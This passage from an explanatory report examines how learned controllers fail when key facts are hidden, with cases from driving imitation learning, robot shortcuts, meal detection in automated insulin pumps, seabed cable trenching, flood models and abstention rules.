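Developers can also restrict the information the expert receives. In driving simulators, the expert is often a program that receives the exact position and speed of every road user, including those hidden from the student's cameras. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed such an expert so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the cameras' view, drove more slowly in darkness or heavy rain, and braked for nearby hazards without relying on exact speeds. The study then trained the same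 student on the same amount of data from each version of the expert.

The student's average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of 36 routes, each about 2 km long, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of much shorter routes. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The expert's score did not change, so the student improved because the expert had become easier to copy. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from hiding information and how much from more cautious driving, since both changed together. The method is harder to apply to human drivers, because nobody can tell a person to ignore a pedestrian whom the camera has missed.

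### Asking the expert and testing causes

When a model has the right information but relies on the wrong part of it, developers can let it act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. If the model with the dashboard light fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels that frame "brake". The light is off in that frame, so the new example contradicts the rule the model learned. The best-known method of this kind, DAgger, repeats this process many times, so the expert must remain available. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds of expert answers in one simple control task and tens of thousands in another.

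They reduced the number of questions to the expert by testing causes through interventions, which means setting a variable oneself and watching what follows. For example, switching the dashboard light on by hand would show that the driver ignores it. Their method trains one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then asks the expert about the situations where the actions based on different subsets differ most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger in the two control tasks, but it did not work in the video games.

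A variant that does not query an expert lets the network act with different subsets of inputs and compares the total rewards. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each input helps or hurts and assumes that these effects add up. In the control tasks, it identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. In two of the three video games, it matched a model that had never received the misleading input. de Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings. This variant also requires a score for each run, and some of those runs use the wrong inputs, which is harmless in Pong but could cause a collision on a road.

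Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only on each demonstration's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influenced the expert. The method doesn't require rewards or further questions to the expert, but someone must be able to set the starting state. They demonstrated it on two small simulated systems. In medicine, the equivalent would be to vary patients' care at random, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical.

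Neither questions nor input tests solve the problem in the earlier braking example. Even if an expert labels every dangerous moment correctly, a model that receives only the vehicle's speed can't distinguish those moments from safe ones. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that the expert observes and the model doesn't from noise that neither observes. Its method uses the earlier course of events as an instrument, meaning a quantity that helps predict the model's current inputs but is unrelated to the noise. The method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it can help only to the extent that history carries information about what the model is missing, which it doesn't when a brake light comes on suddenly.

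### Causal diagnosis after a failure

After a failure, engineers need to know which part of the system's behaviour caused it. Uber's rerun of the Tempe data tested many changes at once, so it could not show this. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure that undoes changes one at a time.

The procedure treats the learned controller as a table that gives an output for each small range of inputs. A simulator replays the failure with randomly altered tables until one succeeds. The procedure then moves the altered entries back towards their original values in steps, keeping each step that does not bring the failure back. It identifies the entries that still differ at the end as the cause, and their new values are the repair.

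They tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. A neural network had failed to get the car to the top within 110 time steps. The repair changed the output for 153 of the table's 252 input ranges. The repaired controller succeeded, but a cause that covers 61% of the table does little to help an engineer understand the network's error. The repair also applies to only one starting position, and another might require different changes.

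If the search finds no successful table, the procedure reports that the controller is probably not to blame. For example, 3,838 failures in a row give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the possible tables would succeed. This is weak evidence, because tables that would fix the problem may exist but make up an extremely small fraction of all possible tables.

The procedure also depends on an exact, deterministic simulator. If the simulator's designers left out the tail light or the treatment that mattered, every replay will omit it too. Causal diagnosis can therefore locate a bad response to facts that are in the simulator, but people still have to discover the missing facts themselves.

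### The same fault in recent robots and driving models

Misleading history remains a problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named one form of it the copycat problem, in which a model repeats its previous action instead of responding to the current situation. In *BPP* (2026), Mark, Liang and colleagues tested how history affects a two-armed robot's performance on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without reopening those already checked. They compared a model that received only the current camera views, one that also received past views sampled at regular intervals, and their own, which received the current views and a few key moments from the past.

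| Task | Current views only | With past views | With key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Take apart and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average success | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

Using past views lowered the success rate in two tasks, although every task required memory to be done reliably. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as that motion would have come next in the demonstrations.

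Mark and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations that cover too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and people who demonstrate a task well rarely show what to do after a mistake. The researchers use a separate vision-language model (one trained on images and text) to detect key events, such as a drawer being opened. Many different histories then reduce to the same few images. Somebody still has to specify which events matter for each task, and the model takes several seconds to recognise one.

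In the mug task, the model with ordinary past views caught up once it had enough demonstrations, whereas no number of demonstrations would reveal the missing brake lights.

The same problem can occur even when a model is told its task in words. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that they can learn to infer the task from the camera angle or the background instead of the instruction. A training method that discourages this often eliminated the shortcut in simulation and on real robots.

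Some developers now use driving models that can also answer questions about why a manoeuvre is necessary. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes reliance on shortcuts as an unsolved problem in models that go directly from sensor data to driving. It cites results from CausalDriveBench, a test of these models, in which accuracy on questions about causes was uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the car's path. A model may therefore correctly answer that the car should brake for a pedestrian while its braking depends on something else. Changing the pedestrian and the suspected shortcut separately and observing the car's response would be a better test than asking the model for a reason.

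## Automated insulin delivery: meals the pump is not told about

An automated insulin pump has no sensor for food, so each meal is a hidden variable unless the user enters it in an app. If the user doesn't, the software has to infer the meal from its effects, and a wrong inference can lead to a dose of insulin that can't be removed from the body.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin keeps glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years and can also cause a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones. Too much insulin makes glucose fall, which can quickly cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Trials therefore report time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L).

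### A pump that can add insulin but not remove it

A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, typically every five minutes. Software on a phone or in the pump uses the readings and a record of recent doses to calculate how much insulin to deliver. The pump gives a slow background supply (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses), for example at meals.

Many of these programs use model predictive control, a conventional engineering method in which equations describe how insulin and food change a person's glucose. At each reading, the software compares its last forecast with the measurement and corrects its estimate of the body's state. It then forecasts glucose under different future doses and picks the doses that keep glucose closest to the target. The forecast includes a meal only if someone has entered it, so just after an unannounced lunch it can show glucose holding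 steady.

If the software has given too much insulin, the pump can only stop adding more. Suppose a user's background supply is 1 unit an hour and the pump delivers 3.75 units for a meal that never happened (both figures are invented). Withholding the same amount by switching off the background supply takes 3.75 hours, and by then most of the extra insulin has acted, so the user has to eat sugar instead.

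### Why waiting for glucose to rise costs time

Developers first tried to fully automate insulin delivery. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that glucose rose after meals in these early studies, so developers turned to hybrid closed-loop systems, which adjust insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals. The announcement lets the pump deliver insulin before the food affects glucose.

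Meal announcements are often missing or wrong. *Advanced Closed-Loop Control System Improves Postprandial Glycemic Control* (Garcia-Tirado, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) tested a fully automated system on adolescents because they often do not announce meals. People who do count their carbohydrates often miscount. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people overestimated the carbohydrate in 49% of meals containing less than 30 g and underestimated it in 64% of those containing 60 g or more.

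The first sign of an unannounced meal is rising glucose. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues found that the rise became detectable only about 20 minutes after eating, because the gut needs time to absorb the food and glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood. The rise takes longer to detect after fatty meals. Insulin from a pump already acts more slowly than food raises glucose, and waiting to detect the meal delays the insulin by another 20 minutes or more.

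Waiting for another glucose reading makes the inference that the user has eaten more reliable, but the food then has another five minutes to raise blood glucose. Good's theorem assumes that making an observation has no such drawback.

### Inferring a meal, and imagining one

Suppose the software forecasts 120 mg/dL and the sensor reads 145. The extra glucose usually comes from food. Some programs detect meals by checking for such a gap between forecast and measurement, others apply thresholds to how fast glucose is rising, and others use a neural network trained to recognize the readings that follow meals. In *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) distinguish these explicit detectors from implicit methods, which give more insulin when glucose rises unexpectedly, without determining whether a meal has occurred.

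If the software fails to detect a meal, glucose stays high for hours. If it detects a meal that did not happen, it may deliver insulin with no food to offset it, and glucose can fall dangerously low. Sensor noise or a natural early-morning rise in glucose can look like the start of a meal.

False detections can make up a large share of the total even when the detector seldom errs. In an invented example, a person eats three meals a day. The sensor takes 288 readings a day, and for simplicity each meal counts as one of them, which leaves 285 readings without a meal. The detector finds 83% of meals and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other readings. That gives 3 × 0.83 ≈ 2.5 true and 285 × 0.005 ≈ 1.4 false detections a day, so the share of meal doses that are unfounded is

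$$\frac{1.43}{1.43 + 2.49} \approx 36\%.$$

The detector correctly classifies 99.5% of the readings without a meal, but there are 95 of those for every meal. When the base rate of meals (how often they occur) is this low, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. To bring the share of alarms that are false down to 10%, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 1,000 readings without a meal. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more meals or detect them later.

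Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of such methods. In the median study, the method detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were actual meals, which is much better than in the example. But 38 of the studies used only simulated patients, and few reported both detection and glucose results. Learned detectors tended to raise fewer false alarms per day than the other kinds but miss more meals, and no approach was best on every measure.

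A system that detects most meals, but detects them late, can still control glucose less well than one that is told about them. *A Deep Learning Framework for Automatic Meal Detection and Estimation* tested a neural network in simulation, where it detected 76% of meals after an average of 38 minutes. The review reports that glucose was in the target range 77.8% of the time with this method, compared with 84.7% when the simulated patients announced their meals.

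A different sensor could detect a meal sooner. One study in the review recognised eating from wrist movements within 5 to 6 seconds, but it trained a separate model for each wearer. Wrist movements also reveal little about how much carbohydrate the food contains, so the insulin dose would still be uncertain.

### A trial of neural-network meal detection

Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues added a neural network to a conventional predictive controller and tested it on people. They trained the network on 199 simulated patients, each followed for 14 days, who took no insulin for a third of their meals. Its inputs were 32 quantities from the previous two hours, such as how fast glucose was changing and how much insulin was available, along with the hour of the day. The network estimated the probability of a meal and assigned the meal to one of five size groups. When the probability exceeded 0.86,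 an app alerted the user and recommended a dose.

Fifteen adults enrolled and 13 completed the trial. Each ate the same breakfast without announcing it on two supervised visits, once with the predictive controller alone and once with the meal detector added. On the visit with the detector, participants could also have lunch, to provide more meals for testing it.

The network detected 20 of 24 meals (83.3%), on average 25.9 minutes after they began. With so few meals, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62.6% to 95.2%. One of the missed meals was high in fat and raised glucose slowly. Four of the network's 24 detections were false.

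In the four hours after breakfast, the detector significantly reduced the time above 180 mg/dL, by 10.8 percentage points. Neither of the trial's two primary outcomes, time in range and the total rise in glucose after the meal, differed significantly. Time in range rose by 9.1 points, but the interval (−1.5 to 22.9) includes zero. The evidence of benefit is therefore weaker than the result for high glucose alone suggests. Median glucose was similar in both groups for the first two hours and differed only later, which illustrates how much the delay limits the benefit.

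In one false detection, a participant had eaten sugar to treat low glucose, and the network classified the recovery as a meal. An insulin dose at that point would counteract the treatment. The researchers plan to switch off detection after a user reports eating sugar for this purpose, but this would still rely on the user to announce something, and people with low glucose may be too confused to do so. None of the four false detections raised a standard index of low-glucose risk above the threshold for increased risk.

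The share of false detections would probably be higher in ordinary life, because the visits took place in the daytime and included two meals within a few hours. Ibrahim and colleagues put the trial's rate at 1.0 false detection per day. If that rate applied day and night to someone eating three meals a day, about 29% of the detections would be false (the author's estimate). The figure would be lower if false detections were less frequent at night, as they might be.

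The trial also did not test full automation. The user had to confirm each meal, and an investigator checked each dose. Investigators changed slightly more than half of the doses for real meals, nearly always upwards, by 0.35 units on average.

### How systems without announcements compare

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of insulin delivery with and without meal announcements. It tested an open-source system that does not learn to recognize meals. Adults with type 1 diabetes used the system and announced their meals for 12 weeks, then 73 of them were randomly assigned to stop or continue announcing for another 12 weeks. In the last two weeks, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment for earlier results, time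 in range was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, or about half an hour a day, with a 95% interval from an hour and a half less to 25 minutes more.

Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, report that leaving meals unannounced met the trial's criterion for being no worse than announcing them. They note that the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, so the result may not apply to everyone. The gap between the two approaches is smaller than in many simulations. A likely reason is that real people forget and misjudge meals, whereas a simulated patient can announce every one correctly.

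*Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) tested another system on people aged 14 to 60, for five days under supervision and then for a week at home. *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, a summary by the Canadian patient registry BETTER, reports that time in range was 6 percentage points higher than with the participants' usual care, mainly because of less high glucose at night, and that nobody needed a manual meal dose. But usual care included pumps with no automation, so the gain does not show that leaving meals unannounced is better than announcing them.

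A smaller trial, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), compared a week on a system called AIDANET with a week of usual care in six adults. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Six people are too few to establish a difference of that size. A larger trial comparing the algorithm with and without announcements was recruiting, according to TrialX's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*.

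These systems use learning to very different extents:

| System | Response to an unannounced meal | Learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues' system | detects the meal and recommends a dose | yes, for detecting meals and forecasting low glucose |
| Open-source system in Wilkinson and colleagues' trial | gives small, frequent doses as glucose rises | no |
| AIDANET | gives small doses calculated by a neural network | yes, as the controller |
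| CamAPS HX | adjusts doses by model predictive control | no, but it recalculates the user's response to insulin |

AIDANET's network replaces a predictive controller by imitating it. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's, and that it needed about 11 kilobytes of storage instead of 3,500. Imitation works well here because the original controller, unlike a human driver, has no information that the network lacks. But the network also has no more information about meals than the original had. For the system in Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues' trial, BETTER mentions only models, estimates and personal history. *Improvement in Day and Night Glycemic Outcomes* (Cobry, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, 2025), by several of the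 same researchers, calls a fully closed-loop system "AI-Based", but that label doesn't specify which part is learned.

The British company CamDiab, which makes CamAPS HX, has since brought a fully closed-loop mode to market. Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* reports that the algorithm received European approval for type 1 diabetes in January 2026. The company's announcement, carried by Diabetes-Kids' *CamDiab und mylife Diabetes Care läuten eine neue Ära im Diabetesmanagement ein*, gives 1 September as the launch date in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It describes positive feedback from nearly 1,200 early users, but such feedback cannot replace a controlled comparison of their glucose. Most other systems still need users to announce meals. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a new consensus framework that defines what a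 system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop.

### Safeguards for a dose that cannot be taken back

The pump can add insulin five minutes after a dose that was too small, but it can't remove insulin after a dose that was too large, so there is good reason to give less than the best estimate of what a meal needs. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues reduced the dose by 1% for every minute since the estimated start of the meal. For a 30 g meal and a user who needs 1 unit per 10 g, the full dose is 3 units. If the user responds 25 minutes after the meal began, the app recommends 75% of that, or 2.25 units, and after 45 minutes it recommends 1.65 units. The reduction also limits the harm when the system detects a meal that didn't happen, but it leaves glucose higher after real meals.

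The open-source system divides the dose further. According to Lal and colleagues, it gives repeated small boluses while glucose is rising and cuts the background supply, so that insulin is delivered earlier. In an invented example, if each bolus is 0.5 units and a false rise ends after three readings, the user has received 1.5 units instead of a whole meal dose. The software doesn't need to confirm that there was a meal, because it can adjust delivery at each reading. Similarly, staying still after the collision would have left the Cruise car able to move later.

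Small doses can still add up, so some systems also limit the total insulin active in the body. With a limit of 4 units and 3 still active, for example, the pump can give only 1 more, however much the next rise in glucose looks like a meal. This protects against several false alarms in a row. But the limit has to be high enough for a large real meal, so it can't rule out harm from a single large mistake.

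Pumps can also stop delivery when the software forecasts low glucose. In the meal-detection trial, both versions of the system used a neural network for this forecast. Stopping delivery works best when the software predicts the fall early, because insulin already delivered keeps acting. Both versions also returned to the preset background delivery if the connection to the sensor or pump failed. This is a sensible default for a few hours, but it adds no insulin for a meal eaten while the connection is down.

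Asking the user is a strong check on a meal the system has wrongly inferred, since people nearly always know whether they have just eaten. Waymo's remote agent had the harder task of judging a scene through cameras. But the user may be asleep or busy, and frequent questions bring back some of the work that automation was meant to remove. CamAPS HX leaves the initiative with the user. According to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, it has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions that make delivery stronger or weaker, but trial participants were told not to use them routinely.

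Some experimental pumps also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so that they can counteract an insulin overdose instead of only waiting for the insulin to wear off. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a trial with nine adults in which a system delivering insulin, glucagon and a third hormone, pramlintide, reduced the time below 70 mg/dL to 0.9%, from 4.7% with insulin alone. Time in range was slightly lower, at 81% compared with 83.3%.

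### Exercise as a second missing fact

Exercise usually makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose that was right for lunch can be too large if the user goes cycling an hour later. This can happen even when the software inferred the meal correctly and estimated its size well, because the user had not yet exercised when the pump gave the dose.

In Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues' trial, low glucose interrupted 16 of 82 supervised exercise sessions, about one in five, and the participants had to take sugar. BETTER reports that glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL during or after these workouts. The system handled meals without help but still often failed to prevent low glucose during exercise, even though staff were present and knew the participants were exercising.

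Users of the open-source system can announce exercise by temporarily raising their glucose target. But Lal and colleagues point out that this is easy to forget, particularly when people exercise less often than they eat. They add that the extra step may discourage some people from exercising at all.

A watch can detect exercise from heart rate and movement. The system that Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested had such a function, but they did not use it in the trial. Detection lets the pump cut delivery as soon as exercise starts, rather than after glucose falls, but the insulin from lunch is already in the body. To give a smaller dose at lunch, the software would need advance notice of the bike ride. Sensors on the body can't provide that, but a calendar or a regular routine might provide a clue.

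## A seabed cable trencher: expert knowledge added to sensor data

An insulin pump's software detects an unannounced meal only through its delayed effects. A machine that buries power cables in the seabed has a similar problem with soil, but its front tools reach each stretch of soil a few minutes before the part at risk does. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this delay and the beliefs of four experts to build a small model that warns of harmful loads. They tested it on records from two offshore wind farms, Kaskasi II in the German North Sea and South Fork Wind off the US East Coast.

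### Slowing down before the load rises

The trencher is a remotely operated vehicle that a crew controls from a ship. It drives along a cable that already lies on the seabed, and its water jets loosen the soil so that the cable can sink. At the back, a cable guide pushes the cable down to the required depth. If the force on the cable exceeds a safety limit, the guide retracts to protect the cable. This may leave the cable too shallow, in which case the trencher has to make a costly second pass over a partly buried cable.

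Driving slowly gives the jets more time to form the trench but uses more expensive ship time. Engineers set a cautious speed before a project from a fixed model of the soil, then adjust it during the work using a dashboard that can lag by up to 15 minutes. On one recorded cable, productivity was 56% higher than the engineers' model predicted, so there was room to go faster. The new model is meant to predict load peaks three minutes ahead so that the crew can slow down in time. A warning on the dashboard could arrive too late, so the researchers made the model small enough (32 kilobytes) to run on a microcontroller in the machine.

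The load rarely reaches the retraction limit, so the researchers trained the model to predict sudden surges instead. They count a moment as a peak if the load is at least 2.5 standard deviations above its average over the surrounding 10 or 20 minutes, or 3 above its average over the previous 30 seconds. This definition includes a modest surge in a calm stretch but excludes a load that stays high for the whole window. The researchers chose the thresholds by trial and acknowledge that another definition could change which moments count. Because the model was trained to predict surges, a good score does not show that it can predict retractions.

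### What the sensors miss

The trencher records about 650 signals once a second, including track speed, jet pressure, and the load on the guide. None of them measures the soil directly. A separate database lists the depth at which each soil layer begins, and the software calculates what share of a tool's depth lies in each layer. If the guide is 1.5 m deep and a layer extends from 0.9 m to below the guide, that layer's share is (1.5 − 0.9)/1.5 = 40%. This percentage can't show whether there is a hard patch within the layer.

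Boulders are harder still. The sand at Kaskasi had none, so its records don't show how boulders affect the load. At South Fork, the model received a boulder probability, which doesn't show whether a boulder lies directly in front of the guide. The logs record when the crew steered or changed speed, but not why.

Even the recorded signals needed cleaning. The daily report for one cable covered nearly three hours, but trenching began many minutes into that period, so the researchers used only the longest stretch in which the machine moved steadily forward. Some signals gave depth and others elevation, and confusing the two would have reversed the apparent effect of pushing the cable deeper.

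### How a belief becomes a feature

Some of the added knowledge is simple geometry. The front tools are about 15 m ahead of the cable guide. At a typical 250 m per hour, or 4.17 m per minute, the guide reaches the soil they have worked on after

$$\frac{15\ \text{m}}{4.17\ \text{m/min}} \approx 3.6\ \text{minutes}.$$

A heavy load on the front tools can therefore be an early sign of difficult soil, and a model that compares only simultaneous readings would miss that sign. The delay falls as speed rises, from 6 minutes at 150 m per hour to 2.25 minutes at 400 m per hour. The model's time windows are fixed in seconds, and the researchers leave adapting them to speed for future work.

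The rest of the knowledge came from the four experts, who named seven possible causes of load peaks. To test a belief, the researchers specify a signal, a time window and an operation such as a mean or a variance. For example, they test the belief that steady tool loads mean a steady guide load by computing the variance of the guide's load between 100 and 70 seconds earlier. Expert knowledge can make up for limited data here by reducing the number of candidates to test. Without it, trying all 650 signals at every lag up to five minutes would produce 195,000 candidates, and with only 42 cables, many would fit by chance.

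The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For example, if a coefficient were 0.7, a one-unit increase in its feature would roughly double the odds of a peak, raising a probability of 10% to about 18%. The researchers fitted the coefficients for each cable separately and for all cables so far. They accepted a belief if its coefficient had the expected sign and that sign stayed the same from cable to cable.

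| Suspected cause of load peaks | Kaskasi II (42 cables) | South Fork (11 cables) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | not testable | not reported |
| Pushing the cable deeper | confirmed | confirmed, stronger |
| Increasing speed | no consistent effect | not reported |
| Unsteady tool loads | confirmed, less stable | confirmed, more consistent |
| Dense or cohesive soil | inconsistent | one misleading effect |
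| Raising the jetting sword | not testable | not reported |
| Boulders | not testable | no consistent effect alone |

If a feature had no effect, its estimated effect would have the same sign on ten independent cables only about once in 500 tries, so agreement across dozens of cables is unlikely to be chance. But the agreement could also come from a bias that recurs on every cable, such as a habit of the crew.

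### Did the data refute the belief about speed?

The experts expected load peaks when the trencher sped up. The coefficients for increases in speed fluctuated around zero, and Scaramuzza and Tamburri call the belief refuted. They also suggest that a real effect might not show up because crews choose to speed up when conditions are good, or adjust the jets beforehand.

Suppose speeding up doubles the chance of a peak, from 2% to 4% in easy ground and from 4% to 8% in hard ground (the figures are invented). If crews always speed up in easy ground and never in hard ground, the log will show a 4% chance of a peak whether or not they speed up. A controller that used this log to treat speeding up as harmless, and sped up in hard ground, would double the risk there. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the people in charge had already acted to reduce the danger, so the model could not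 learn about it from the data.

The time windows are another reason for doubt. The researchers tested changes in speed over the previous 3 seconds and between 60 and 36 seconds earlier. By their calculation, soil that the front tools had less time to loosen would reach the guide after about 3.6 minutes. The data therefore did not support two specific versions of the belief, but they did not refute the belief itself.

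### Testing only on later cables

Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so if researchers shuffle them before setting some aside for testing, the model trains on near-copies of the test cases. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data on attacks against industrial control systems, reports that this can raise scores substantially. The effect was modest in *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall in Bangladesh, where models that used only calendar information scored 0.867 on randomly chosen test cases and 0.849 on later years. The random split raised their scores because the training data included rain at other stations on the test days.

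Scaramuzza and Tamburri avoided this by training on the cables buried so far, testing on the next one, and repeating the process along the sequence. They also scaled the signals using past cables only. But they seem to have chosen which beliefs to include in the model based on all the Kaskasi cables, including those used for testing. With so few features, the resulting bias is probably small.

The model scored 0.84 on AUC (area under the curve), the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, where guessing scores 0.5. The paper says the model anticipates peaks "up to three minutes ahead" but doesn't report how the score changes with warning time. The AUC also doesn't show how many alarms are false, which depends partly on how rare peaks are.

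To measure what the experts' knowledge contributed, the researchers compared the model with an otherwise identical one that used raw signals. When both detected the same share of peaks, the model with the experts' knowledge had about half the false-alarm rate. This comparison is better than most in the field. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that monitor machine health, found that only a minority of studies remove the added physics and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

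Some of the gain could still come from using changes and variances at all, rather than from the experts' choice of signals. A fairer comparison would apply the same operations to signals chosen without the experts' help. The researchers also don't publish the actual false-alarm rates, and a drop from 40 false alarms a shift to 20 would matter much more to a crew than a drop from 2 to 1.

### Advice tested on old records

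The researchers estimate that the model's speed advice would reduce non-productive time by 11%. If a fifth of a crew's time is non-productive, that would save about 2% of the crew's total time. They calculated the 11% by replaying the advice against the recorded campaigns, without a crew following it.

The loads were recorded at speeds the crews chose, so any estimate of the load at a different speed advised by the model has to assume how speed affects load. The same study found no consistent effect of speed on load peaks. The estimate may still be roughly right if crew behaviour hid the effect, but the records can't confirm that. The researchers call the 11% indicative and propose a live trial, which would also show whether crews keep following the advice after several false alarms.

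### Harder soil at South Fork

South Fork had harder and more varied soil than Kaskasi, which makes it a test under distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the conditions of use). Both confirmed beliefs held there. The researchers don't report an AUC or a false-alarm rate for this site, so we know that the relationships kept their direction but not how well the model predicted peaks. They claim only that their method transfers, not the particular coefficients.

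The new soil data also produced a misleading pattern. Peaks seemed much less likely in one very dense layer, and a crew that relied on this might have sped up in hard ground. The researchers examined the stretches of cable behind the pattern and found that it was an artefact. The layers' shares always add up to one, so a high share of one layer means lower shares of the others, and the soil also changed along with the phases of the work. The researchers could trace the error because each feature has a single readable coefficient.

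Boulder risk alone had no consistent effect, but peaks became more likely where it coincided with another dense layer. This combined effect is physically plausible, but the researchers found it while exploring several possibilities in data from 11 cables, so it needs testing at a third site.

### Physical knowledge outside the training range

Flood forecasting offers a stricter test of whether built-in knowledge helps in unfamiliar conditions. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models for 531 US river basins only on years without a flood as large as the one expected once in five years. They then tested the models on years with larger floods. One model was a neural network, and another was a hybrid in which a neural network adjusts a conventional model of water moving between storage tanks.

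The two models did about equally well overall, and for floods rarer than once in 50 years their typical errors approached 60%. The network's structure and training limited its predictions to 83.9 mm of runoff a day, so it could not predict the largest floods however much rain fell. The hybrid had no such limit and predicted higher peaks. But it routes all water through storage, which fits dry regions poorly because heavy rain there can run straight off the surface, and the pure network tended to do better in them. The hybrid also can't add water that is missing from its rainfall data. In two basins, more water flowed out than was recorded as rain, either because the measurements were too low or because snow had melted.

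A purely learned model can also violate basic physics. *HydroTuring* (2026) tested a neural network for flood forecasting with storms up to ten times the largest in its record. The network predicted that only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain would become runoff, although the soil in the test could hold no more than 320 mm. A rule that water must be conserved would have exposed this error.

False physics is harder to notice when the learned part can compensate for it. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) tests a deliberately wrong "Nonsense" model, in which rain enters the deepest storage and moves up through the soil. On British rivers, the model had a median score of 0.511, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. When a neural network could vary the model's parameters from day to day, the score rose to 0.801.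 A hybrid with plausible physics scored 0.839, and a network with no built-in physics scored 0.865.

These tests used ordinary later years, so they don't show how the nonsense model would handle an extreme flood. But they show that a hybrid can score well even when the knowledge built into it is false. The trencher's logistic regression is much less able to compensate for a false belief, and fitting it to the data can shrink that belief's coefficient towards zero. But the same test can also reject a true belief, as the speed example shows.

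## Models that abstain and robots that ask for the missing fact

The trencher's designers added expert knowledge before the model went into use, but a model in use can still meet cases that neither its data nor its experts covered. It may then do better to abstain by passing the decision to a person or a simpler controller. A robot that understands language can also ask someone for the missing fact. To do either, the system must find some sign in the data it has that a fact is missing.

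### When abstaining is worth its cost

The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. Under Chow's rule, a machine should decide only if the expected cost of an error is below the cost of abstaining. If its best answer is right with probability $p$, an error costs $C_e$ and abstaining costs $C_a$, it should decide when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_a.$$

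Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and calling a person carries a loss of 5. The machine should then decide alone only if its decision is more than 95% likely to be right. If an error carries a loss of only 10, a likelihood above 50% is enough.

The rule works well if $p$ is accurate for the case at hand, but $p$ is often inaccurate when a fact is missing. In the earlier example of the object beside the lane, suppose the car could hand the decision to someone else at a loss of 0.8. Based on the log without the movement column, not braking has an expected loss of 0.6, so under the rule the car decides for itself and drives on. For an object that had moved sideways, the expected loss of not braking was actually 54. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs other than the model's confidence.

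### Finding regions with little training data

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, looked for such a sign in the training data. A classifier's confidence usually depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between two classes. This makes sense where there are many training cases from both classes near the boundary. Where there are no training cases, only the model's built-in assumptions determine the boundary, but the model can still be very confident about a case far from it.

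They illustrate this with a robot that follows walls using a front and a left distance sensor. The training cases covered only a small part of the possible combinations of readings. A model that predicted sharp right turns was correct in almost 100% of training cases and 66% of test cases. It was highly confident even where it had no training data.

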